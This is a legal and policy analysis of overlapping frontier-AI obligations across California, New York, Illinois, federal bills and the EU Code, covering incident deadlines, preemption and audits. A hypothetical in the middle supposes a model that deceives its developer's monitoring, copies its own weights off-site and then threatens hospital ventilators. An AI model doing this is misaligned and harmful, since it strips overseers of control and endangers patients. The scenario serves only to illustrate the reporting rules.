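Voluntary instruments can be adopted quickly. The six companies signed the Accord less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while Congress still had not passed a frontier safety statute after several years of debate. Voluntary instruments can also cover companies that no single legislature could easily regulate. The Seoul signatories include firms from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Technical guidance such as NIST's can also include detail that a legislature would struggle to keep up to date.

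Guidance and voluntary commitments can also prepare the way for statutes. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Accord leaves open the possibility that legislators will codify its four layers. This route to legislation is an advantage, though a law modelled on what companies already do may not require much more of them.

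Objections to the Accord are mainly about accountability. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed it in October, and ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as calling big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure". The former CFIUS official adds that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. Companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so would delay a profitable release, which is also when the public most needs them to keep it.

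Some official rules are not public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported on the administration's secrecy after it met leading AI companies in August. Such secrecy prevents consumers from relying on promises and makes it hard for small developers to follow standards.

Soft instruments may prevent legislation, but this is less certain. Baker Botts reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", which supports the claim. But Congress had failed to pass a frontier safety statute long before the Accord existed, so the Accord may be more an excuse for inaction than the cause of it.

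The accountability objection is stronger, because a negligence or deception case depends on someone outside the company finding out what it promised and what it did. Signatories of the Accord could partly answer the objection by publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the main findings. Their lawyers may advise against publishing these, since published details would be easier to use in court.

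## Telling a true conflict from overlapping duties

A frontier developer that operates in several jurisdictions will often owe duties to several authorities over the same event. This is inconvenient, but the duties rarely conflict in the legal sense, because the developer can usually meet all of them.

### Four relations between duties

Two duties overlap if the same conduct satisfies both. California, New York and Illinois use the same words to forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that avoids such statements complies in all three states. Overlaps like this are common because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the three states used one template.

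Duties are cumulative if the developer has to perform each one separately. New York and Illinois each require a large developer to file a disclosure statement with nearly the same contents. Each state requires its own filing and payment. The developer must renew the New York statement every two years and the Illinois statement every year. The texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly both make the statutory duties cumulative with those under other law, so complying with one statute does not excuse a developer from the other.

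One duty is stricter than another if meeting it also satisfies the other. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable, while California and New York do not. A developer that publishes one machine-readable report with the required contents complies in all three states.

Two duties truly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. This would happen if one country ordered a developer to publish a test result and another made publishing it a crime.

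The relationship between two laws can vary from point to point, so it helps to compare their reporting deadlines, recipients, content and follow-up separately. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is stricter than California's 15 days, so a report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. But the reports go to different offices, so the developer still has to send two.

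### What counts as a true conflict

A true conflict requires two binding rules. When guidance contradicts a binding rule, the binding rule applies. Suppose New York's office posted an FAQ that gave developers ten days to report an incident. The Act's 72-hour deadline would still apply, though a developer that had relied on the FAQ could reasonably ask for a lower penalty.

The EU's Code of Practice cannot create a true conflict by itself. If one of its measures required something that a binding statute prohibited, a signatory could obey the statute and show compliance with the AI Act in another way. It would lose the convenience of relying on the Code for that point, but it would not have to break the law.

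Even when two rules are binding, the developer should check that both apply to the facts, that neither has an exception, and whether one merely leaves optional what the other requires. For example, California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code calls for a published summary only when that is needed to reduce risks. That measure does not forbid publishing more, so a signatory can comply with both.

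The test used here assumes that the developer stays in the business that both laws regulate. A company can escape most conflicts by leaving one of the markets, so if leaving counted as obeying both laws, hardly any conflict would be a true one. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). Federal law barred a painkiller's maker from changing its warning label, while state law made it liable if the label was inadequate. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's suggestion that the company could comply with both laws by no longer selling the drug.

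### Stolen weights and the legal triggers

Suppose that at 09:00 in San Francisco on Monday 1 March 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that one of its models has deceived the company's monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server. The model was doing ordinary coding work for the company at the time, and nobody is hurt. The company used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, sells it in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the EU Code.

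Not every regime requires a report when a model's weights are stolen. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), unauthorised access to weights or their removal is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A further category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so it does not apply while the stolen copy sits unused on a server.

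Gluck's comparison of the California and New York laws could mislead readers who rely on it. It adds "loss of property" to the loss-of-control category, which might seem to cover valuable stolen weights, but neither statute contains those words in that category.

Only the deception category remains. The model in this example deceived its developer's monitoring outside any test meant to elicit deception, so the open question is whether it did so in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

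A highly capable model on a server outside the company's control would seem to increase the risk of harm on the statutory scale (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), especially if someone can run it without the company's safeguards. The company could reply that its tests showed the model could not cause harm on that scale. If the tests were good, this argument might succeed, and the company would then not have to report to any state.

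The calculations below assume that the deception category applies. If a human hacker had stolen the weights without any deception by the model, none of the three states would require a report unless someone was injured or a catastrophic risk materialised.

The EU Code covers the theft more directly. According to METR, its five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes the unauthorised removal (exfiltration) of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself.

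The AI Act's binding duty is less certain to apply here. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of weights that injures nobody may qualify only if losing exclusive control of them counts as serious harm to property. A late report might therefore breach only the Code.

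### When each clock starts

California requires the report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), this means a company must report only once an incident has definitively taken place. If the company needed until Wednesday to confirm that the deception category applied, it could argue that the deadline was Thursday 18 March. A cautious company would count from Monday and file by Tuesday 16 March.

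New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) mentions only the determination. If that were the only trigger, a company could delay its deadline by putting off the decision.

Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief standard, so the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows, even if no committee has classified the incident. If Monday's findings are enough to support a reasonable belief, the company must report to both states by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March.

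The company may have known enough before Monday to start the 72-hour period. If an on-call engineer saw the relevant logs at 22:00 on Saturday 27 February but told the lawyers only at 09:00 on Monday, the states could argue that the company learned the facts when its engineer did. On that view, the 72 hours would end at 22:00 on Tuesday 2 March, leaving the lawyers 37 hours.

Under the EU Code, the five days run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, so the company should report by Saturday 6 March. EU rules on calculating time often move a weekend deadline to the next working day, but they govern legal acts. The Code isn't a legal act, so waiting until Monday would be unwise.

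The table gives the deadlines if the company had the necessary facts at 09:00 on 1 March. Times are Pacific.

| Regime | Ordinary recipient | Nobody hurt | Imminent risk to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | Also tell an appropriate authority by 09:00 on Tuesday 2 March |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 09:00 on Thursday 4 March | Also tell an appropriate authority by 09:00 on Tuesday 2 March |
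| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 09:00 on Thursday 4 March | Also tell an appropriate authority by 09:00 on Tuesday 2 March |
| EU Code | AI Office | Saturday 6 March | Saturday 6 March, unless the incident also falls into a category with a shorter deadline |

### An imminent risk to life

Suppose the company also discovers on Monday morning that the copied model has entered a hospital's network and could shut down ventilators at any moment. All three states have a faster rule for critical safety incidents that could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. Once a developer learns of such a danger, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency that has jurisdiction.

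One call to the FBI might satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states if the FBI is an appropriate authority for the incident. It is less clear whether the call also replaces the ordinary reports. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that the urgent disclosure is enough. Illinois's text doesn't include those words. The reports are short, so filing them is much easier than arguing afterwards that they weren't required.

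The 24 hours begin when the company discovers the danger, which may happen after the theft. If it learned about the ventilators at 15:00 on Wednesday, its urgent disclosure would be due at 15:00 on Thursday, six hours after the ordinary New York and Illinois reports. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so an event that endangers one patient but falls outside the four categories does not trigger it.

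The EU Code's deadlines, as METR lists them, have no 24-hour category for a danger that has not yet caused harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the model had already caused one at the hospital and the company learned of it on Monday, the report would be due on Wednesday 3 March.

Under the Code, the company would have ten days to report a death, until 11 March, but would still have to report the theft within five days, by 6 March. In the American states, if the escaped model caused a death, the loss-of-control category would apply, so the company could no longer avoid reporting by disputing the deception category.

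None of these deadlines gets shorter when copied weights may be impossible to recover. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no way to escalate an incident on the ground that its harm would be irreversible, no duty to report near misses, and no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report.

### Why the fastest report may not be enough

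Suppose the company sends New York a three-paragraph report on Thursday morning. It has met the shortest ordinary deadline, but the other authorities have received nothing. Illinois requires a report to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In the EU, Article 55 requires reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The required contents of the reports also differ. An Illinois report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short and plain statement describing it. The reporting mechanisms in California and New York cover the same points, plus whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Under the EU Code, according to the Future of Life Institute, signatories also report the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective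 actions and the root cause.

A company will seldom know the root cause after three days, but it can report what it knows and complete the account later. In the EU, signatories send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a company files its first EU report on 4 March, the next is due by 1 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. The three states allow an amended report but do not require one, so a company that follows New York's procedure everywhere will miss the EU update due on 1 April.

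Sending the same explanation to every authority may not work. Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU regime. The states need an explanation of why the model's deception increased catastrophic risk, but that explanation doesn't show the AI Office what kind of cybersecurity breach occurred.

A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies may want to report it anyway. In the EU, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A precautionary report to a state is slightly more awkward because the company has to explain why the incident qualifies. It can say that it reasonably believes the incident does and is still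 investigating.

The company should keep the facts consistent across its reports. New York's office may pass an incident report to other government entities, and officials may notice if the company described a minor malfunction to one authority and a serious escape to another.

A legislature can reduce paperwork by accepting one report in place of another. California and New York can let developers follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, though New York still requires a copy of each federal report. Illinois has a similar scheme, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore replace the reporting procedures in California and New York but not in Illinois.

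### Responses to overlapping duties

One option is for the developer to follow the strictest practice everywhere. It could investigate every serious incident on a 72-hour schedule and keep a single record with everything the EU might later need. An engineer who discovers a problem could then raise the alarm without first working out which law applies.

A single worldwide reporting deadline works better as an internal procedure than as a public promise. Suppose a company writes in its California framework that it will report every serious incident worldwide within 72 hours. It then takes four days to report an incident that only the EU Code covers. The report is on time under the Code, but the company has broken its own framework and California can seek a penalty.

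Another response is to prepare a separate document for each market. The developer can use one factual record to write a short New York report and a longer European one. This avoids giving either authority information it did not request, but it takes more staff time and makes inconsistencies more likely. For example, a team might correct a mistake in the European report and forget to correct it in the New York one.

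A developer can also withhold a model from a market, though it then loses customers and people there lose access to the product. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

A company that withholds a model from a jurisdiction avoids only the duties that depend on releasing it there. If the company in the example had never put its model on the EU market, it would have a strong argument that it owed the AI Office no report. Withdrawing the model on 2 March would not excuse it from reporting what it had discovered on 1 March. Stopping sales in New York would also not end its duties in the state if its staff there continued to develop or operate the model.

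### Whether EU rules shape conduct worldwide

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's comparison with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is open to dispute. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than GDPR compliance. Once companies had rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data to meet the GDPR, running a weaker parallel system for other countries made little economic sense.

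An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. European customers might receive full risk assessments while others get the minimum that their own law requires. Producing two sets of documents costs relatively little once the model has been built. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. The EU could influence those changes only if it specified its requirements early enough.

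Iradukunda (2025), whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, expects the EU to have more influence. Iradukunda argues that all the safety measures in the EU Code apply at the model level, and that customising models for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes the global baseline for its signatories. When the Code came out, CSET suggested more cautiously that its safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

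Iradukunda's argument is convincing for the security of model weights. A thief needs only one copy, so a company that protected its weights well in Ireland but badly in Texas would not have protected the model. The argument is also fairly strong for safety training, because if that training differed by market, a developer would have to train and test a separate version of the model for each one.

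The argument is weaker for safeguards outside the model, such as filters on users' requests, because a developer can set them differently in each country. It is weakest for reports, because governments outside Europe do not automatically receive the incident reports that go to the AI Office, even though their people may benefit from a model that the Code made safer.

Both sides are largely predicting what companies will find cheapest. Comparing signatories' safeguards inside and outside the EU would provide better evidence than either prediction.

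### Costs mistaken for conflicts, and secrecy

In the March example, the company has to send first reports to five offices, and the EU expects updates for months. These duties do not conflict, because the company can send all the reports, though it could fairly ask legislators to simplify the requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. That is accurate, but a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

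A true conflict may displace one of the duties or give the company a defence, depending on which governments made the rules. The extra expense of meeting overlapping duties normally does neither, so a company that skips the Illinois report because it has already reported to New York has broken Illinois law.

Following the strictest rule does not always satisfy the others, because one law may require a developer to publish what another requires it to keep secret. Suppose a foreign security agency tests a model under a law that forbids the developer to reveal that the test took place. The developer then releases the model in California, where SB 53 requires its transparency report to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. Disclosing the test would break the foreign law, but omitting it may breach SB 53.

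The developer should first check whether it can redact the information. All three states allow redactions to protect trade secrets and security or to comply with federal or state law, but none mentions foreign law. If revealing the test would expose a weakness that hackers could use, the cybersecurity ground may apply, which would remove the conflict. If the foreign agency merely wants to keep its interest in the model secret, none of the grounds clearly fits, and the developer probably faces a true conflict.

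Those redaction rules cover only documents a developer publishes. They would not help if a foreign law prohibited the developer from reporting an incident to an American authority.

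## Conflicts between levels of government

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law, so an act of Congress prevails over SB 53 if the two conflict. A federal agency's regulation also prevails if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. A conflict between SB 53 and a foreign secrecy law is harder to settle because no court has authority over both.

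Preemption occurs when a rule from a higher level of government displaces a state or local rule. A preempted statute stays in the state's code until the legislature repeals it, but courts will not enforce the displaced part. As of December 2026, Congress has not preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Most of the federal effort against state AI laws has come from the president and his agencies, who have much less power than Congress to displace a statute.

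### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes a clause that displaces state law. Since 2016 the Supreme Court has read such clauses according to their plain wording, without a presumption in the states' favour. No such clause covers frontier AI. Congress came closest in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

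Field preemption applies, with or without an express preemption clause, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states may not add their own rules, even ones that match the federal rules. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to fail to carry federal immigration papers, although federal law already required people to carry them. A developer could not use this argument against SB 53 today because there is no federal frontier safety statute, and voluntary testing agreements and the White House Accord do not amount to regulation by Congress.

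Conflict preemption covers two situations. In one, a company cannot obey both federal and state law, which is the true-conflict test applied within one country. Suppose a federal export control order forbids a developer from disclosing how well its model finds software flaws, while SB 53 requires a summary of its risk assessments in the transparency report. SB 53 allows redactions to comply with federal law, so the developer can obey both. The redaction rule doesn't cover incident reports to the state. If an incident report had to include the forbidden information, the federal order would prevail for that information, and the developer would still have to submit the rest of the report.

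Federal law can also preempt a state law when a company could obey both, if the state law obstructs what Congress or an authorised agency set out to do. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned a federal rule that let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while they phased in airbags. A driver claimed that Honda should have fitted an airbag. A ruling for the driver would have removed that choice, so the Supreme Court held that the federal rule preempted the claim.

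A company might argue that SB 53 obstructs the administration's policy of light AI regulation. To succeed, it would have to show that a federal statute or valid regulation establishes that policy. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

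States also face a limit that applies even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that limit harder to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from elsewhere, so the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. The producers also argued that the burden on trade outweighed any benefit to Californians, and lost five to four. Most justices accepted that courts can still weigh burdens against benefits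 in some cases.

SB 53 would probably survive this test. It doesn't discriminate, because it treats a developer in Texas exactly as it treats one in San Francisco. Unlike a farmer, who can keep a separate herd for California, a developer can't do a separate training run for each state, so a framework written for California governs the model everywhere. This gives developers an argument about excessive burden that the pork producers lacked. But SB 53 mostly requires documents whose content it leaves largely to the company, and writing them costs a tiny fraction of what the model costs.

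A company with hardly any link to California would be best placed to challenge SB 53. The law has no express territorial limit, and the *Ross* decision left room for an older objection to state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A Paris developer with no Californian staff, customers or operations could therefore resist a penalty. New York's RAISE Act is less exposed to this challenge because it covers only models with a link to New York.

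A disclosure law can be challenged under the First Amendment as well as on preemption and interstate commerce grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that the framework duty also compels speech. California would answer that a description of tests and safeguards is factual safety information. That seems the better argument, but no court has decided the question for frontier AI.

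### What the president and agencies can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to the part of a federal broadband grant that does not pay for building networks.

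The order binds federal officials but does not repeal any state statute, because the Constitution gives the president no power to do that by instructing his own staff. The Supreme Court set a similar limit on presidential power in *Youngstown* (1952), when it rejected President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Developers had to comply with SB 53 from the day it took effect, three weeks after Trump signed the AI order.

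The task force can sue to block a state law, but it needs one of the legal grounds above or another constitutional one. Under the funding condition, a state can keep its law but lose the grant money. Whether the administration may withhold that money depends on the statute that created the grants.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework is therefore a proposal in the five-tier method and has no effect on state law.

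The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s proposed policy statement of 1 July is legally more ambitious. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC's theory is that federal regulation implicitly preempts a state law such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

EPIC is right about the statement itself, which would be only persuasive guidance even if the FTC adopted it. But Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deception, is a federal statute, and a state law that forced a company to deceive consumers would conflict with it. The FTC would have difficulty showing that any state law does this. If a state made a company adjust its model's answers, the company could usually tell users about the adjustment and obey both laws. The theory applies even less to SB 53,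 which requires companies to publish information and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

| Federal move | Status in December 2026 | What it can do to a state AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Binding on federal agencies only | Start lawsuits and threaten grants; a judge has to block the law |
| White House legislative framework | Proposal | Nothing unless Congress enacts it |
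| FTC policy statement | Proposal; persuasive guidance if adopted | Support an argument in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal (a bill) | Displace state duties, if Congress enacts it |

The administration has also used political pressure. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, and that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but it may have stopped more state regulation than any lawsuit has so far.

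### The Colorado suits, and the missing test case

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered the best chance of a ruling, although it was not a frontier safety law. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The AI company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over it, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge ruled. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

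The suits therefore left no precedent. A court might have upheld the old act, or struck it down for a reason unrelated to federal AI policy. The suits may have helped persuade legislators to retreat, but they were not the only pressure, since Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order.

No lawsuit challenging SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois statutes have not taken effect, which would make an early challenge harder. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but its duties may be too close to what large developers already did, and its penalties too small, to justify the publicity of suing over a safety law.

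In November four advocacy groups sued five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under an older Californian law, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on the state's unfair competition law, which applies to businesses of every kind, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* in Boston 25 News. Federal bills on frontier AI have generally left such laws in place, so even a broad preemption clause might not end this case.

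### The FRONTIER Act and its predecessor

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft would have barred states for three years from adopting, keeping or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. It would not have affected general laws or rules on the use of AI after release.

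DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office preferred to call the laws "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between the two terms. The states would have lost their own statutes, but their attorneys general could have enforced the federal version.

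Replacing state rules with a federal one can weaken a duty. The draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned a minimum under state law into a federal maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state law.

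*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. They put the frontier safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

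Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft. Its list omits whistleblower protection, so an engineer dismissed for reporting a danger could probably still sue under SB 53. But Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit. Doug Fiefia, the state legislator who wrote Utah's bill, was criticising that earlier limit when he told a panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

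The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means new in time, statutes that states had already passed would survive. If it means additional to the federal duties, those statutes would lose whatever they add to those duties. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting laws supports the second meaning, because a state mostly enforces laws it already has. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also supports it, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But a court starts from the text, and a sponsor's summary is only modest evidence of what the rest of Congress voted for.

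On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would convert the clause to floor preemption, under which federal law displaces weaker state rules but not more protective ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

### The Illinois audit under both versions

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act would require a third party to check each year whether a large developer had complied with its own framework, much like the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028. The two measures define a large developer differently. The Illinois test is whether revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The federal test covers the previous 36 months and requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.

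Three hypothetical developers each have a model above 10^26 operations. The first is a leading laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years. The second is the AI arm of a retail group that has $3 billion in annual revenue but has spent only $700 million on AI. The third is a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in spending. In the table, "new" means additional to the federal duties, and the revised bill is assumed to keep the audit section.

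| Developer | Illinois law alone | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Annual audit | Federal audit; Illinois audit displaced where it adds anything | Federal audit, plus any more protective Illinois terms |
| Retail group | Annual audit | No annual audit | Illinois audit |
| Start-up | No audit | Federal audit | Federal audit |

The bill as introduced could free the retail group from the Illinois audit without putting a federal one in its place, because section 9(b) protects any "artificial intelligence developer", whatever its size, while the federal audit applies only to large developers. If the bill set only a floor, Illinois could still require its audit. The start-up would have to be audited under either version, which closes a gap in the state laws for companies with huge training budgets and few customers.

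The leading laboratory would also meet the bill's "very large" threshold, so it would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. This requirement is more protective than Illinois's procedural audit, so Illinois would have little reason to object.

A court would have more trouble deciding which law is more protective when the two differ on points of detail. Suppose federal law requires the auditor to have more technical expertise, while Illinois law requires the company to publish more of the audit report. A judge could compare the statutes as a whole or requirement by requirement, and the results would differ. The outline of 19 November, as reported, does not settle who decides. Until the text does, a careful company would commission one audit that meets the stricter rule on every point.

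Timing could create another gap. If the bill as introduced became law on 1 March 2027, Section 9 would presumably apply at once, since it sets no later date, but the federal framework and audit duties would not fall due until 1 March 2028. For that year, California might be unable to enforce its framework duty even though the federal one had not begun. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty applies.

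### Prospects after the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined bill in December. The November elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

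H.R. 9925 lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A Democratic version could pass the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate. A presidential veto is also a serious possibility, because a federal minimum that lets California and New York set stricter rules is hard to reconcile with the White House's request for one minimally burdensome standard. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, far more than the Democrats have.

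*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports similar doubts at the December panel. Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive law could pass within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one to be signed in that time. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. A developer planning for 2027 should assume that the state statutes will apply.

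### One national standard or several state laws

Supporters of a national standard argue that companies selling across the country should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He added that the costs fall most heavily on small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

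Those figures cover state AI laws of every kind. They also depend on CCIA's assumptions, since about $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The argument that state rules are inconsistent is much weaker for frontier safety. Only three states have frontier safety laws, all three used the same template, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard already. A small business that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no obligations under any of them.

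A better argument for federal rules is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. An attack that starts with a model in California can shut down hospitals in Ohio, and Ohio's voters have no say over California's SB 53. Federal agencies also have access to classified intelligence that a state emergency office lacks. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should deal with these risks.

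The disagreement is mostly about whether states may go further than federal law. Defenders of the states point out that they acted while Congress did not, and that a state can change its law sooner than Congress can when the technology changes. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the technology industry would "weaponize" a preemption clause in court. That fear is reasonable because the word "new" leaves so much room for litigation. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct clashes.

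A federal floor, which states may exceed, suits frontier safety better than a ceiling, which they may not, because the extra cost of a stricter state rule falls on a few very large companies and a federal standard that proved too weak could take years to amend. However, a floor would not guarantee companies a single rulebook, which is what many of them want from federal legislation. If Congress insists on a ceiling, the federal duties should be at least as strong as the state duties they replace and take effect the day those duties end.

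### Coordination written into the statutes

States can also reduce duplication themselves, as SB 53 does with its clause on designated federal standards for incident reporting. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a federal document qualifies only if it is also intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require a report to California.

Designation affects a developer only if it declares to the Office of Emergency Services that it wants to use the federal route. The developer then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates SB 53 if it falls short.

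Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a safe harbor, which is fair, though it covers only incident reporting. The company must still meet California's requirements for a framework and transparency reports. The office must also withdraw a designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, so California keeps control of the decision, which it would lose under preemption.

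New York and Illinois have similar clauses, and Illinois requires a federal standard's audits to be at least as rigorous as its own. The FRONTIER Act's audit section might meet that condition, so Illinois could choose to accept compliance with the federal standard even if Congress set only a minimum standard and left the state's law in force.

Illinois doesn't let its cities regulate frontier models. The state constitution gives larger municipalities broad powers of self-government, known as home rule, but lets the legislature reserve a subject for the state. SB 315 does this by declaring the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Chicago therefore can't require its own audit or incident report.

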